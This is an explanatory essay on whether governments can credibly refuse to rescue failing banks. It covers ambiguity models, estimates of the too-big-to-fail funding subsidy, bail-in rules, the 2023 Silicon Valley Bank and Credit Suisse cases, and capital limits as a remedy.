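A government might hold back from rescuing a bank, even without having committed to do so, if it is unsure how widespread the trouble is. In *Uncertainty as Commitment* (Nosal and Ordoñez, 2013), the first bank's trouble may be isolated, in which case a healthy rival can buy the bank, or it may be the start of a wider crisis. The government can learn which by waiting to see whether another bank gets into trouble.

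Suppose a rescue costs 3, and letting the first bank fail in a wider crisis would cost 10. The government lets the first bank fail if it thinks the chance of a wider crisis is below 30 per cent. Every bank then wants to avoid failing first, since only later ones get help. If all of them hold the same amount of cash, each can avoid failing first by holding slightly more. The others respond in the same way, until they are all as careful as they would have been if the government had credibly promised no rescues.

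The government does not randomize here, and would rescue the first bank if it were sure of a wider crisis. The effect is weaker if which bank fails first depends on luck, or if banks insure one another so thoroughly that the timing of a failure reveals its cause. The effect also depends on having many banks of similar size. When one bank is so large that nobody can buy it, the government must rescue it even if it fails first, so that bank has no reason to be careful. Smaller banks then need only be slightly safer than the large bank, which Nosal and Ordoñez describe as a shield for the smaller banks' risk-taking.

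### Vague policies that everyone can predict

Freixas cites a count by Charles Goodhart and Dirk Schoenmaker in which the authorities rescued 73 of 104 failing banks and closed the other 31. An authority could produce such a record by choosing at random, with a 70 per cent chance of rescue, or by always rescuing the banks whose failure would do the most harm. Random rescues would give every bank some reason to worry, but if the authority always rescued the most dangerous banks, those banks would have no reason to worry, even if it said little about its policy.

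Investors' reactions suggest that they expect something closer to the second. In 1984, American regulators rescued the bank Continental Illinois. It had funded risky investments with unguaranteed deposits from around the world, according to American Action Forum's *Reconsidering Too Big to Fail*. The head of the deposit insurer later said that the bank's collapse might have threatened more than 2,000 others. When another regulator acknowledged that year that some banks were too big to fail, the shares of large banks rose and those of small banks fell. The announcement must have given investors new information, so the earlier vagueness had left some doubt about which banks were safe.

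The failure of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008 surprised lenders who had expected a rescue. *Bailout Uncertainty in a Microfounded General Equilibrium Model of the Financial System* (Cukierman and Izhakian, 2011) distinguishes between lenders who know the probability of a rescue and lenders who do not. It treats Lehman's collapse as an event that made lenders take seriously rescue probabilities they had previously ruled out. On this account, vagueness did little to restrain lending while lenders felt sure of a rescue, and then frightened them at the worst time. A lottery with known odds would avoid that sudden change, but no central bank is known to have used one, and officials would find it hard to tell a bank's customers that they had lost their savings in a draw.

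Borrowing costs give a rough measure of how much investors expect a rescue. In *The End of Market Discipline?*, Viral Acharya, Deniz Anginer and Joseph Warburton compared American bonds from 1990 to 2012. They found that the largest financial institutions saved about 0.3 percentage points a year on average, and more than 1 point at the height of the crisis. A saving of 0.3 points is worth $300 million a year to a bank with $100 billion of bonds. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2014 that the implicit subsidy to the most important banks in 2011–12 was worth $15–70 billion in the United States and $90–300 billion in the euro area. The ranges are wide because it is hard to separate the effect of an expected rescue from other advantages of size, such as bonds that are easier to sell.

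### Making creditors bear the loss

After 2008, governments tried to replace vague policies with resolution rules, which set out beforehand how the authorities will deal with a failing bank and who will bear its losses. The main tool is the bail-in, in which the authorities cancel some of the bank's debt or convert it into shares. Freixas had briefly considered forced conversion in 1999.

In his example, the bank with 45 of uninsured debt is worth 80 and owes 90, so converting 10 of that debt into shares makes its assets cover its remaining debts. The bank stays open, the state pays nothing, and the uninsured lenders are still owed 35 and own shares, whereas closure would leave them with 5. The government no longer has to choose between an expensive rescue and a destructive closure, so it has less reason to break a promise not to rescue banks. Lenders who expect to bear losses should also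 charge risky banks more.

A bail-in does not help a bank that owes all 90 to insured depositors, because there is no other debt to convert. International rules therefore require the largest banks to issue enough debt that can absorb losses. A conversion can also frighten creditors of other banks. If the resulting panic would do 15 of damage, a government that considers only the current case will still prefer to spend 10 on a rescue.

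Investors seem to have taken the new rules seriously, at least in calm years. In 2014, the US Government Accountability Office reported estimates from 42 statistical models of banks' bond funding costs. In all 42, large banks paid less than smaller ones in 2008 and 2009, but in more than half, they paid more from 2011 to 2013. When the office assumed that banks were as risky as in 2008, large banks again had an advantage in most of the models, so calmer markets may explain some of the change.

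In *The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (2025), Antje Berndt, Darrell Duffie and Yichao Zhu find that, for a given risk of insolvency, the largest American banks paid considerably more to borrow after Lehman's failure than before it. They infer that investors now think rescues much less likely. The direction of this change is more certain than its size, because their method depends on an assumption about how likely investors thought a rescue was before 2008.

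### The failures of March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets, so it was not among the largest banks, for which the strictest rules were designed. About 94 per cent of its deposits were above the insurance limit of $250,000. On 9 March 2023, after the bank announced a loss on its bonds, customers tried to withdraw $42 billion, and regulators closed it the next day. On 12 March they closed Signature Bank in New York and announced that depositors at both banks would get all their money, under an exception for risks to the whole financial system.

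| | Uninsured depositors | Shareholders | Bondholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank | Fully protected | No protection | No protection |
| Credit Suisse | Fully protected | Received about 3 billion francs in UBS shares | About 16 billion francs of the riskiest bonds written off; others protected |

Ambiguity about rescues worked badly in the American cases. Depositors had left enormous sums in Silicon Valley Bank without looking closely at its risks, yet they were not confident enough of a rescue to keep their money there when trouble came. The government then covered them all, which gives large depositors at other banks less reason to be careful. But it did not rescue the owners and managers, so the episode is weaker evidence that bankers can gamble safely.

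The decision also fits the too-many-to-fail model better than the too-big-to-fail one. Rising interest rates had reduced the value of bonds at banks across the country, which had about $620 billion of unrealised losses on securities at the end of 2022. Interest rates are one of the common risks that Acharya and Yorulmazer named in 2007. The government in Nosal and Ordoñez's model waits to learn whether the problem is isolated, but the actual government took no more than three days to protect depositors at the first large bank to fail.

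Officials then tried to restore the ambiguity. On 21 March, Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen said that similar protection could be warranted if runs on smaller banks threatened to spread. The next day she said she was not considering insurance for all deposits, and bank shares fell. In May, the deposit insurer estimated that covering uninsured depositors at the two banks cost about $16 billion and proposed recovering it through a levy on other banks, which spared taxpayers but charged banks that had been more cautious.

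Credit Suisse was a harder test of resolution rules because it was one of the very large banks they were written for. It had tens of billions of francs in debt that the authorities could convert into equity, and the Swiss regulator had prepared a plan to do so. On 19 March, the government instead used emergency powers to arrange the bank's sale to UBS, supported by very large loans from the central bank and up to 9 billion francs of protection against losses. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, argued that following the plan would probably have set off an international financial crisis.

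The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates these rules internationally, concluded later that year that the plan had been a workable alternative. Nobody can know whether it would have worked, because the authorities did not try it. UBS gave up the state's guarantees in August 2023 and the state lost nothing on them, which makes the sale look better. But the sale also left Switzerland with a single bank even larger than Credit Suisse had been.

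### Whether governments will follow their own rules

Critics of binding rules expect this kind of retreat. *Towards Time-Consistency in Bank Regulation* describes a cycle in which people get around the rules, sometimes with the government's tacit consent, and legislators close the gaps when calm returns. On this view, better incentives for regulators would not end the cycle, because time inconsistency causes it.

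Europe's record of imposing losses on bank creditors is mixed. In June 2017, the authorities sold the failing Spanish bank Banco Popular to Santander for one euro, after wiping out its shareholders and junior bondholders. Later that month, Italy closed two banks in the Veneto region and spent nearly €5 billion to help another bank take over their healthy business. Ordinary savers held many of the bonds at Italian banks, which made it politically much harder to impose losses on creditors. Governments seem most likely to follow the rules when a willing buyer is available and the creditors are professional investors, but those are also the cases where governments have the least reason to break them.

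Departing from the rules can also cause problems. In October 2025, a Swiss court held that the regulator had unlawfully written off Credit Suisse's riskiest bonds, and the regulator said it would appeal. Investors who buy such bonds accept losses under stated conditions, and they will want a higher return if they think officials may improvise new conditions.

A bank still needs cash the morning after a successful bail-in, and the central bank may be the only lender willing to supply it. Tucker's (2023) report for the Swiss finance ministry, *Regimes for Lender of Last Resort Assistance to Illiquid Monetary Institutions*, therefore treats emergency lending as part of the wider system of supervision and resolution. Kakes and van Schoot (2026) classify the many forms of this lending in *Central banks as liquidity providers of last resort*. This variety lets governments support a bank without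 calling it a rescue, so a ban on rescues would also have to specify which loans it allows.

A government that makes failures less likely depends less on its ability to refuse rescues later. Chari and Kehoe, in *Bailouts, Time Inconsistency, and Optimal Regulation*, show that limits on firms' debt reduce the problem when governments cannot commit to refusing bailouts. If the owners of Freixas's bank had put up 30 instead of 10, the bank would have owed 70 when its assets fell to 80, and could have repaid everyone without a rescue. Such a limit takes effect in ordinary times, when officials do not have to choose between breaking a promise and allowing a panic.

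Switzerland has moved in this direction. In June 2025, its government proposed that UBS fully fund its foreign subsidiaries with its own money, which could require up to $26 billion more capital. UBS objected that this would disadvantage it against foreign rivals. Because Switzerland depends on UBS, its one remaining giant bank, that objection carries more weight. The bank's size can therefore help it resist tighter capital rules as well as win a rescue.
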